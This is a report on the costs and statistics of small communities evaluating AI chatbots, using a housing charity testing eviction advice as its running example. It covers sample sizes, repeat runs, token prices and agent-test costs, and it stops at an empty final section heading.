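# What it costs small communities to evaluate the AI they use

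## What a community evaluation is and what has to be paid for

In a community evaluation, a small group tests an AI system on the questions its own people ask and grades the answers by standards it has chosen. Charities, tenants' associations, clinics and speakers of smaller languages have reason to want such tests, because their members and clients already take problems to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI companies and universities publish many test results for these chatbots, but most don't cover these problems. Small groups are also short of the money and working hours that a test requires.

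*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people that researchers at the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Seventy-seven of them shared their conversations, which included questions about evictions, deposits and rent. The researchers left the quality of the replies to later work. A housing charity in England can therefore assume that some of its clients have already had an answer from a chatbot, but it does not know how good that answer is.

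The correct answer to a tenant's question about eviction can depend on the date and the type of housing. Since May 1, 2026, private landlords in England have been unable to issue new "section 21" notices, which let them evict tenants without giving a reason. The UK government's *Private renting is entering a new chapter* explains that different rules apply to people who rent from a council or housing association, live in student halls or lodge in someone's home. A chatbot that repeats the old rule, or gives a council tenant the rule for private renters, will be wrong, however fluent its answer.

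Individual stories describe both helpful and flawed AI housing advice. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a client who came to a housing clinic with nine legal grounds that appeared to come from AI. The issues were real, but some of the advice was incomplete and some "subtly but significantly off". Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* describes two tenants who could not afford lawyers and overturned the order using AI legal software. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reports that an estate agency compared three AI tools and got differing guidance on tenancy rules, though estate agents have their own reasons to discourage people from using chatbots. The charity cannot work out from these stories how often its clients get bad advice.

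It can't learn this from the developers' scores either. OpenAI published a legal result when it launched its GPT-6.2 Astra model in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra's pass rate on a test called Harvey LAB-AA was more than double that of a rival, Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, explains in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) that it consists of 120 private tasks in fields such as mergers, capital markets, tax and bankruptcy. The legal AI company Harvey modeled the tasks on work at large law firms. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gives an example in which the model must search through the contracts in a fictional $458 million takeover and write a memo for the deal team. The model does this as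 an agent, meaning that it works in many steps and uses tools. A high score is decent evidence of legal skill, but poor evidence that the model will correctly describe what changed in England on May 1, or ask a frightened tenant who her landlord is before answering her.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which builds tools for community testing, sorts evaluations by purpose in *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*. Some measure raw capability, some measure risks such as misuse, and some measure performance in a particular setting or culture. The charity needs the last kind, which CIP considers underdeveloped.

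In this report, "small community" covers nonprofits, local associations and speakers of smaller languages, none of whom employ anyone to test AI. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (Rotter and Bailkoski, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that adoption was uneven and more common in larger organizations. But a group may also need to test a system it never adopted, as with the housing charity, whose clients picked their chatbot without asking the charity.

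### The steps of an evaluation

The charity needs a behavioral evaluation, which judges an AI system by what it says or does in response to set questions or tasks. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* puts this kind of testing on the first of four levels, below studies of whether people keep using a product, whether it changes what they think and do, and what impact it has. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is working on impact, with a trial of a chatbot that gives people housing advice before they reach a crisis. If the chatbot gave correct answers but nobody acted on them, it would pass a behavioral evaluation and fail that trial. Still, it makes sense to run the cheaper behavioral evaluation first, and J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders against asking for impact studies too early.

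The first step is to choose the criteria for a good answer. A research group at Stanford drafted 22 possible criteria for answers to legal questions, then took them to legal experts and members of the public. The list in Stanford Law School's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* includes plain language, empathy, clear next steps, referral to a service that can help, and no errors about deadlines or procedure. Criteria can conflict, since a complete answer is rarely short. Somebody has to decide whether a kind, readable answer with the wrong deadline passes, and the charity will want its advisers and some of its clients to take part in that decision.

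The next items to pay for are the questions and the rubric. A question is one prompt or task in the test, and N is the number of questions. The best questions are modeled on what people have really typed. One person quoted in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* wrote "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit" and asked what to do. Test-writers tend to tidy such questions and supply the missing facts, which makes the test easier than real use.

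The rubric is the written list of criteria graders use to score an answer. Harvey's rubric for the takeover memo has 57 pass/fail criteria, and the task counts as done only if every one passes. When Artificial Analysis first published results in July 2026, the leading model met 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks. A housing charity faces the same choice of scoring rule on a smaller scale, and might give partial credit for tone but none for a wrong eviction date. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) describes a rubric closer to its needs, with criteria for an automated legal intake system's follow-up questions that were developed by talking to intake workers.

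There is little official guidance on these early steps. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), which Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts, does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests. The US standards agency NIST has begun to address this. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for organizations that want their own test.

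Answers are mostly collected by software called an evaluation harness, which sends the questions, stores the answers and computes the scores. It usually reaches the model through an API, the paid interface for programs, not the chat product that people use. AI companies charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. The price of having a model produce its answers is the inference cost. A group can also download an open-weight model, whose files are available to run on its own or rented hardware. Because the same question can get a different answer each time, the harness sends each question more than once. Each time is a repeat run, and k is the number of runs.

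The charity's clients, however, use the chat product, which may search the web or have instructions that the API version lacks. If the two differ, somebody may have to type the questions into the product by hand.

People or models can grade the answers. Community reviewers, who are paid or volunteer members of the affected group, can judge whether an answer is clear, respectful and usable. Expert reviewers, here housing lawyers or trained advisers, check whether it is correct. A judge model scores another model's answers, and each answer it scores counts as one judge call.

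The charity must then check the judge model's grading by having people score a sample of the same answers and comparing the results. Small organizations can do this. The nonprofit CareerVillage wrote 183 quality indicators for its AI career coach and tested the reliability of each with certified human coaches, according to its article for CEP. People also disagree with each other, so a second person should score some of the same answers.

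Reporting means writing down the questions, the rubric, the name and version of each system, the dates, who graded, and the margin of error. The dates matter because models and the law change, and a change in either is a reason to run the test again. In July 2025 the housing solicitor Giles Peaker found that Google's AI summary showed searchers a claim he called absolutely untrue, that the law sometimes allowed councils to evict tenants to house asylum seekers. He described this in Nearly Legal's *Artificial Stupidity and real hazards* (2025). A day after he published it, readers told him that the same search now returned the opposite answer and cited his post.

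### What "credible" means

An evaluation is credible if its questions reflect real use, the testers have checked its grading against people's, and its margin of error is small enough for the decision at hand. Professional researchers often miss this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. The reviewers also had some trouble agreeing with each other. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

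One of their recommendations suits small groups. A smaller set of questions, carefully chosen to represent the whole range, can be more valid than a large one and costs less to run. The charity has an advantage in choosing these questions because it has years of real inquiries on file, though it would have to remove personal details first.

How credible the charity's evaluation needs to be depends on how it will use the results. If it is choosing which of two chatbots to link to from its website, it needs to know which does better on the same questions. Graders who are a little too strict with both probably won't change the ranking, and a wrong choice is easy to undo. If the test shows no clear difference, the charity can choose on price or privacy, provided that neither chatbot makes dangerous errors. Even this weaker standard requires realistic questions and some check on the grading.

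A public claim of harm needs much more evidence. If the charity tells newspapers that a named chatbot gives tenants wrong eviction advice one time in five, the company will ask where the questions came from and whether a lawyer checked each error against the law on that day. Peaker faced a similar challenge when a commenter ran the same search, got a different summary and suggested that Google tailors its results to each user. Peaker could answer that at least five people had independently got the same response before he published. This showed that the error was not unique to his search, but not how common it was. To claim a frequency, the charity would need expert reviewers, saved and dated answers, and a narrower margin of error, all of which cost more.

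### The cost formula

The steps translate into a sum:

Yearly cost = D + R × [M × N × k × (a + J × g) + L × w] + U

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| D | Design and set-up: agreeing on what matters, writing the questions and rubric, preparing the harness |
| R | Rounds: how many times a year the group runs the whole test |
| M | Models or products under test |
| N | Questions |
| k | Repeat runs of each question |
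| a | Average price of one answer |
| J | Judge calls per answer |
| g | Average price of one judge call |
| L | Human ratings in each round |
| w | Average price of one human rating |
| U | Hosting and upkeep for the year, including staff time to revise the questions and write up results |

One round produces *M* × *N* × *k* answers. Each answer costs *a* to produce and *J* × *g* to grade by machine, where *J* is the number of calls to the judge model per answer. *J* is 1 if the judge applies the whole rubric at once, and 10 if it makes a separate call for each of ten criteria. Human ratings have their own term because people usually score only a sample of the answers. If people score every answer and there is no judge model, *J* is 0 and *L* is at least *M* × *N* × *k*.

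In an invented example, a charity asks two chatbots 100 questions three times each and collects 600 answers. If two reviewers each rate the same 100 answers, L is 200. With two rounds a year, the charity pays for 1,200 answers and 400 human ratings. A third chatbot would add 600 answers a year, but the number of ratings would rise only if the charity enlarged the sample.

D and U are fixed costs because they do not depend on how many people benefit from the test or how many answers the graders score. The costs inside the brackets are variable. They grow with the number of answers or ratings, and the charity pays them again in every round. D is not entirely fixed, since a larger N means a longer test, which takes longer to write. Most of D is incurred in the first year. Volunteers can reduce w to zero in cash, but their hours are still a cost and belong in the budget.

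The formula has no term for the size of the community. If the questions and standards are the same, a test for 300 tenants on one estate costs as much as a test for every renter in England, so the cost per person is far higher for the estate. API credits, the prepaid model use that some AI companies give away, can reduce a and g, but they do not pay for the meetings, the reviewers or the upkeep.

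## How many questions and repeat runs a credible result needs

A charity that doubles both the number of questions and the number of repeat runs pays for four times as many answers, but the extra questions add much more precision than the extra runs.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

Suppose the housing charity draws 100 questions at random from its past inquiries, and a chatbot passes 80 of them. The charity wants to know how the chatbot would do on all inquiries of this kind, and a different 100 would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that testers report this uncertainty with every score. The usual formula for it is:

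Margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here *p* is the pass rate as a fraction, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If the charity repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true pass rate. With 80 passes out of 100 the margin is 7.8 points, giving a range of roughly 72% to 88%. Turning the formula around gives the number of questions for a chosen margin:

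| Pass rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. A charity that doesn't know what score to expect should plan for 50%, which requires the most questions. Like the cost formula, the formula for the number of questions doesn't include the size of the community.

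If a charity asks a chatbot 100 questions about eviction and 20 answers are wrong, it might claim that the chatbot gives wrong advice one time in five, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. With 246 questions and the same share of wrong answers, the range narrows to between 15% and 25%. The charity could also keep its 100 questions and make the weaker claim that the chatbot is wrong more than one time in ten. That may be enough for a newspaper, and it saves writing 146 more questions.

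The margin of error accounts only for chance in which inquiries are sampled. If advisers pick the inquiries they remember because a chatbot got them wrong, the measured failure rate will be too high no matter how many they pick. The margin also doesn't account for grading mistakes.

The formula is also unreliable for small tests. If a chatbot passes all 20 questions, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies certainty that the chatbot never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true pass rates. At 100 questions, the ranges that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, an older formula that free software can compute. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval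 runs from 84% to 100%. If a charity finds no dangerous errors in 100 answers, the true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 3.7%.

### Comparing two chatbots on the same questions

A charity that only wants to know which of two chatbots is better can manage with fewer questions, provided that it gives both the same ones. In this invented example, chatbot A passes 80 of 100 questions and chatbot B passes 70:

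| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 66 | 14 |
| A fails | 4 | 16 |

If each chatbot had answered a separate set of 100 questions, the charity would have to combine the uncertainty of both scores. The margin of error on the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or 11.9 points, so A's 10-point lead could be luck.

When both chatbots answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap between them. The gap comes only from the 18 questions on which the chatbots disagree, and the margin becomes 1.96 × √((0.18 − 0.10²)/100), or 8.1 points. A's lead is now somewhere between 2 and 18 points, so A is probably better. To get the same margin with separate questions, the charity would have needed about 218 for each chatbot. Miller calls this gain "free" because it comes from the analysis and requires no extra answers.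 The gain is smaller when the chatbots tend to get different questions wrong.

If a test's margin of error only just matches the expected lead, the test will miss a real lead about half the time. Miller gives a formula for how many questions are needed to have a chosen chance, usually 80%, of detecting a real difference. If the chatbots disagree on 18% of questions, as in the example, the charity needs 134 shared questions to detect a 10-point lead, or 291 for each chatbot if the questions are separate. Detecting a 5-point lead takes 558 shared questions. Miller's own example, a 3-point difference between two models, takes 969. Few small charities will write that many, and a 3-point difference probably shouldn't decide which chatbot they link to.

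Ranking a longer list is harder. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 models on 99 programming problems but could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models on a small set of prompts, then resampled the prompts to see how often each model kept its place. The bottom two models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. A small test is therefore better at ruling out a bad chatbot than at finding the best one.

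### Repeat runs or new questions?

Scores vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and a chatbot may pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. If *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question, the margin of error is:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √((B + W/k)/N)

Extra runs shrink only *W*, while extra questions shrink everything under the root.

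How much repeats help therefore depends on how inconsistent the model is. Zhou and colleagues measured this by giving each of 16 models every problem five times, under two different prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the typical model, *W* was about a third of *B*, and even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the margin by only 14%. The largest possible reduction for any model was 23%.

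The estimates below apply their typical ratio to a chatbot with an 80% pass rate.

| Questions | Runs of each | Answers | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | ±7.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±7.0 points |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | ±6.0 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±4.5 points |

The ratio comes from programming problems and models set to vary their answers relatively little, so a chatbot giving housing advice may be less consistent. Miller works through a case in which *W* is twice *B*. In that case, three runs of 100 questions would reduce the margin to 5.8 points, but 300 different questions would reduce it further.

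The three answers to one question tend to pass or fail together, so 100 questions with three runs each do not give 300 independent results. When Zhou and colleagues pooled their five runs as if they were independent, the margins of error came out about half as wide as they should have been. The charity should average the runs of each question and work with the 100 averages.

New questions aren't free, however, and somebody has to write each one and establish the right answer. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

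Best k = √((W/B) × (cost of a question/cost of an answer))

On their data, repeat runs start to be worthwhile once a question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The charity should count grading as part of the cost of an answer. Suppose an adviser spends 20 minutes writing and checking a question. If a judge model grades the answers for almost nothing, several runs make sense. If the adviser also spends five minutes grading each answer by hand, a question costs only about four times as much as an answer, and the best number of runs is one.

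Repeat runs help more when the charity compares two chatbots, or the same chatbot before and after an update. Using the same questions in both tests removes much of the variation between questions but none of the variation between runs, so variation between runs makes up more of what remains. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If the charity also cares about one question in particular, such as how long a tenant has to respond to an eviction notice, only repeat runs can measure how often the chatbot gets it wrong.

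A small independent team in Mexico tested the value of repeat runs using its own test, AI4Math, a set of 105 university-level math problems written in Spanish. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on it three times in each of four setups, in Spanish and in English, with and without a request to reason step by step. The team checked all 10,080 answers by hand. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run result. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals. But going from one run to three shrank the standard error, which is multiplied by 1.96 to get the margin, by only about 5%, and it changed none of the team's conclusions about which models were significantly better than others. The extra runs mostly settled the order of models that did not differ significantly.

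The team's own account, *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs*, advises running a small pilot first and using its results to choose the number of runs. It reports that the benchmark, published in 2025, cost about $1,750 in hackathon prizes for creating the problems and $290 for computing, mostly API credits. That total of $2,040 excludes salaries. The team estimates that about three full-time people could repeat the work in three to four months, and for most community groups that much staff time would be a far bigger obstacle than $2,040.

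### Separate results for each language or group

An average score can hide the fact that a chatbot serves one group badly. If the charity wants a result for each of four languages, with a margin of error of 5 points at an 80% pass rate, it needs 246 questions per language, or 984 total. If it splits 246 questions across the four languages, each has about 61 questions and the margin for each rises to 10 points. The margin on the difference between two languages is then about 14 points, so the test would detect only large gaps.

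A random draw from past inquiries makes this worse for minority groups. If 5% of inquiries come from Somali speakers, a draw of 246 will include about 12 of theirs, with a margin of error of roughly 23 points. The charity would have to pick extra questions from that group, then weight the results if it also wants an overall score. Bowyer and colleagues likewise advise testers to analyze the parts of a large test separately, which brings back the problems of small samples.

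Translation is a cheaper way to get 246 questions in each language. It allows a fair comparison between languages because each question has a counterpart in the others, but it will miss problems that only one group has. The charity also can't count four translations of a question as four independent questions when it calculates the overall score. Miller examined a math test whose 2,500 questions were 250 questions in ten languages, and accounting for the translations made the standard error 1.9 times as large.

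The same goes for near-copies in one language. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared ways of choosing 100 math problems from templates, in which only details such as the numbers change. The score typically moved by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. By the standard formula for grouped questions, the 100 problems from ten templates carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. A charity therefore gains little by turning ten deposit questions into 100 with different names and amounts. Questions that share only a broad subject are much less of a problem. In software-repair tasks, which Qiu also studied, the project a task came from explained only about 3% of the variation in results.

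### How researchers have shrunk large tests

Researchers have greatly shortened some large public tests. Flash-HELM is a shorter procedure for running HELM, a broad set of language-model tests that Stanford released in 2022. It gives every model a rough test and saves detailed testing for the top candidates. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that this can cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking. It also describes tinyBenchmarks, which reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

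That error is much smaller than the 10-point margin that the table at the start of this section gives for 97 questions. tinyBenchmarks achieved it because it started with many other models' results on the full test. It used these to estimate how hard each question was and how well the question separated strong models from weak ones. It then selected 100 informative questions and used a new model's answers to predict its score on the rest. A charity that has just written its first test has no past results to work from.

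The savings are smaller for agents, whose tests often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, each expensive to run. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports savings of 2 to 3.5 times.

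The charity can't use difficulty filtering to measure how often a chatbot fails. Suppose a chatbot always passes 60 of 100 questions, always fails ten, and passes half of the remaining 30. Its pass rate is 75%. If the filter keeps only those 30, the score drops to 50%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 500 software-repair tasks in *Evaluating More with Less*. When they used a fifth of the tasks, the result was typically 12.6 points off the full score if they chose tasks of middling difficulty, and 3.3 points off if they chose at random. Ndzomga also warns against using the filter for absolute claims, and says it needs five to ten full runs by earlier agents, and closer to 15 for stable results. A charity that tests two chatbots twice a year would take two and a half years to collect ten runs, and the law may well have changed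 some of the right answers by then.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, save money within each task instead. They trained a small program on past runs to recognize when an agent is clearly going to succeed or fail, and stop it then. Across three agent tests, EarlyEval cut steps by 13% to 26%, input tokens by up to 44.1% and output tokens by up to 29.4%. Scores changed by one or two points on average. But the researchers used more than 21,000 past runs to train it, and they write that it cannot help with the first evaluation on a new test.

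Some savings don't depend on past results. Asgari and colleagues also sorted tasks by visible features, such as type and length, and took some from every category. This reduced the typical error on the software-repair tasks to 1.8 points and gave the lowest error on five of the ten tests. On a set of programming contest problems, though, it did much worse than random selection. A charity could sort its old inquiries by topic and type of housing and draw from each group in proportion to how common it is. If the charity wants examples of bad advice to warn its advisers about, rather than a failure rate, it should look for hard questions. When Asgari and colleagues had a model pick the tasks that looked hardest, 53% of them exposed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks.

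A charity can also test in stages, as Flash-HELM does. Suppose it is considering five chatbots and expects to need 134 questions to tell the best two apart. Giving every question to all five would produce 670 answers. It could instead start with 50 questions and drop any chatbot that trails the leader by more than about 11 points, roughly the margin of error with 50 questions. If three drop out, the other two answer the remaining 84 questions and the total falls to 418 answers, though the charity still has to write all 134 questions.

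## The cost of running the models, by usage fee or on rented hardware

At the prices OpenAI and Anthropic listed in November 2026, the housing charity could collect 600 answers from a cheap model for less than a dollar, or from a top model for about $50. Testing an agent that contacts offices and fills in forms for tenants could cost more than $3,000 for 600 runs.

### The price of one answer

AI companies charge one price for input tokens, which include the question and any instructions sent with it, and a higher price for output tokens, which the model writes. They quote both per million tokens:

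Price of one answer = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)/1,000,000

The cost of running the models is *a* in the cost formula. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A tenant's 75-word question is therefore about 100 tokens, and a 375-word answer is about 500.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the charity also pays for that text as output, even though it may never see it. Google, for example, lists its output price as "including thinking tokens". If a model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, the charity pays for 2,000 output tokens.

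The estimates below assume those 2,000 output tokens and 500 input tokens, 400 of them instructions. The last column adds two web searches per answer and 10,000 tokens of text from the pages found. The prices come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and a separate OpenAI list for GPT-6 Luna. The two companies charge the same at each level.

| Models | Listed price per million tokens, input/output | One answer (estimate) | 600 answers (estimate) | 600 answers with web search (estimate) |
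|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10/$0.50 | 0.1 cents | $0.63 | $13 |
| Middling: GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2/$10 | 2.1 cents | $12.60 | $37 |
| Top: GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | 8.4 cents | $50.40 | $110 |

Web search makes an answer from the cheap model about 21 times as expensive. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 searches for any model, and they also bill the page text as input. A charity that tests questions about recent changes in the law will probably want search switched on, because a model without it may not know about those changes.

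Anthropic and Google halve their token prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply, and OpenAI offers the same discount on *GPT-6 Astra*. At half price, the 600 answers from a top model would cost about $25 without search. A charity rarely needs its test results within the hour, so it should normally take the discount.

Prices can also go up. In October 2026, Google listed Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until December 31, and at double those prices from January 1, 2027. A charity that budgets for this model in December and runs its test in January could pay twice what it planned.

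The least certain number in the estimate is the length of the reasoning, which varies with the model and the question. The simplest remedy is to run a pilot of 20 questions. The API returns the number of tokens used for each answer, so the charity can work out the average cost per question and multiply it by the number of questions in the full evaluation.

### What question-and-answer tests have cost

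Researchers have run large tests for very little money. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models that are supposed to decide cases by fixed rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680, so the model should refuse whether or not the applicant describes a frightening home life. The stories made almost no difference to decisions across 162 prompts covering health care, finance and education. The 16,564 calls to eight models cost $5.35, or about three-hundredths of a cent each, and follow-up runs cost about $45. Each call cost less than even the cheap answer in the table, probably because the models had to return a decision in a set format rather than a page of advice.

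Longer answers cost more. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models, five times each, to list everything they could about 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles. They also ran four smaller experiments on matters such as prompt wording. In September and October 2026 they spent about $705, including retries and trial runs. About $650 went to OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and $55 to a search service that supplied web pages for checking the facts. The main experiment alone would have produced 50,000 answers, so the average answer cost at most about 1.3 cents in OpenRouter fees.

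The $705 excludes the researchers' time and the cost of running the judge model on their own hardware. But anyone who reuses their reference material avoids the $55, which was a one-time cost.

Giordano and Razniewski also compared each model's price with its score, which combined the accuracy of its facts with the share of known facts it gave. More expensive models generally did better, but there were large exceptions. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.222 at $0.17 per million output tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.207 at $5. A charity choosing a model for its website has good reason to include a cheap one in the test.

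### Why agent tests cost so much more

In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested agents on work that resembles a charity's casework. They built 47 simulations from real cases of advocates helping patients get care. In one, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent must find out which insurance plan pays, obtain a prescription and place the order. It must also get the patient's permission before acting. Each of 14 models attempted every case three times, for a total of 141 runs per model.

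| Model | Average steps per case | Cost per case | Cost of 141 runs | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71 | $5.46 | $770 | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | $2.25 | $317 | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86 | $1.44 | $203 | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62 | $0.20 | $28 | 36.9% |

The costs per case are measured averages published in November 2026, and the fourth column multiplies them by 141. The same calculation gives a total of about $3,400 for the whole study. With only 47 cases, the study's confidence intervals were typically 22 points wide, and the best model was not significantly better than the next five.

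An agent costs more than a chatbot mainly because it rereads its own history. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software sends it the instructions and the record of the case at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 500 tokens to the record, half of them written by the agent. The last of 70 steps needs 37,500 input tokens, and all 70 together need about 1.4 million. At Claude Opus 5.5's November prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the run would cost about $6, including $5.67 for input. Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple the input cost.

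Caching can remove much of this cost, because the AI company stores the unchanged part of the input and charges less to read it again. In October 2026, Anthropic charged $0.20 per million tokens for these repeat reads on Opus 5.5. At that price, the invented run would cost about 80 cents. The saving depends on how the software arranges the record, because a change near the start prevents the reuse of everything after it.

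Most small groups cannot afford larger agent tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 across nine models and nine tests. This is less than $2 per run, but a single test can contain hundreds of tasks. One pass through GAIA, a test in which agents answer questions using tools, cost between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the set-up. Doing every HAL run eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise the total to about $320,000.

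Expensive set-ups often did no better than cheaper ones. On a test of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of them, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. On GAIA, a $2,828 set-up got 28.5% right and a $1,686 one got 57.6%. Both the models and the software differed in these comparisons, so it isn't clear which was responsible for the wasted money. HAL also found that having models reason for longer lowered accuracy in most runs.

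A charity that wrote 50 agent tasks would pay roughly $10 to $273 to run them all once at BABA-Bench's rates. It could afford that, but it would also need a safe imitation of the council offices and landlords that the agent contacts. For BABA-Bench, expert advocates had to review every case before software turned it into a simulation.

### Cheaper tokens and longer answers

The price of a token has fallen quickly. In early October 2026, Anthropic listed its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, costs a tenth as much. At the top of the range, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

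A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because newer models may use more tokens. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, reports that in independent testing, Fable 5.2 cost roughly twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 when both used maximum effort. If the price fell by 20% and the cost doubled, the model must have used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The comparison applies only to that setting, and CloudZero has a commercial interest in reporting surprising bills.

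Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons, can affect the cost of a small test more than a price cut. If a top model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer instead of 1,500, the 600 answers would cost about $254 instead of $50. The benefit of more reasoning depends on the model. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the effort from low to high, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.277 to 0.391, mostly because it gave more facts and left fewer subjects blank. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by less than 0.03.

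The housing charity should test the model at the effort setting closest to what its clients get, even if a higher one would produce better answers. Developers usually advertise results from higher settings. Anthropic, for example, reports each model's benchmark scores at the highest effort available unless it notes otherwise.

### Languages that need more tokens

The same question can cost several times as much in one language as in another. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is built from a large sample of text. Letter sequences that are common in the sample become single tokens. The tokenizer splits words from languages that are rare in the sample into many tokens, and in some scripts a single character can take several.

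*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) shows a sample sentence that went from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 27 to 24 in English, so Gujarati went from needing 5.4 times as many tokens as English to 1.4 times as many. This comparison uses only one sentence, which OpenAI chose.

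The problem persisted in 2025. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, gave ten models exam questions in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words split into more tokens. The languages that cost the most to test are therefore often the ones in which a chatbot most needs testing. The study doesn't prove that the splitting causes the errors, since a language with little training text is likely to have both problems.

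For a question-and-answer test, the extra cost is usually affordable. Suppose a language takes three times as many tokens as English. If the model also reasons in that language, the cost of 600 answers from the middling model rises from $12.60 to $37.80. If it reasons in English, only the visible text grows, and the cost is about $20. Even at fifteen times as many tokens, the cost would be $189. The charity can estimate the difference in advance by putting a few translated questions through the company's token counter.

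A limit on answer length can be a bigger problem than the bill. Test software often limits the number of output tokens, and a limit that allows a full English answer may cut off the same answer in Burmese halfway through. The graders would then mark the chatbot down for a fault in the test. The charity should set the limit using the language that needs the most tokens.

### Renting or owning the hardware

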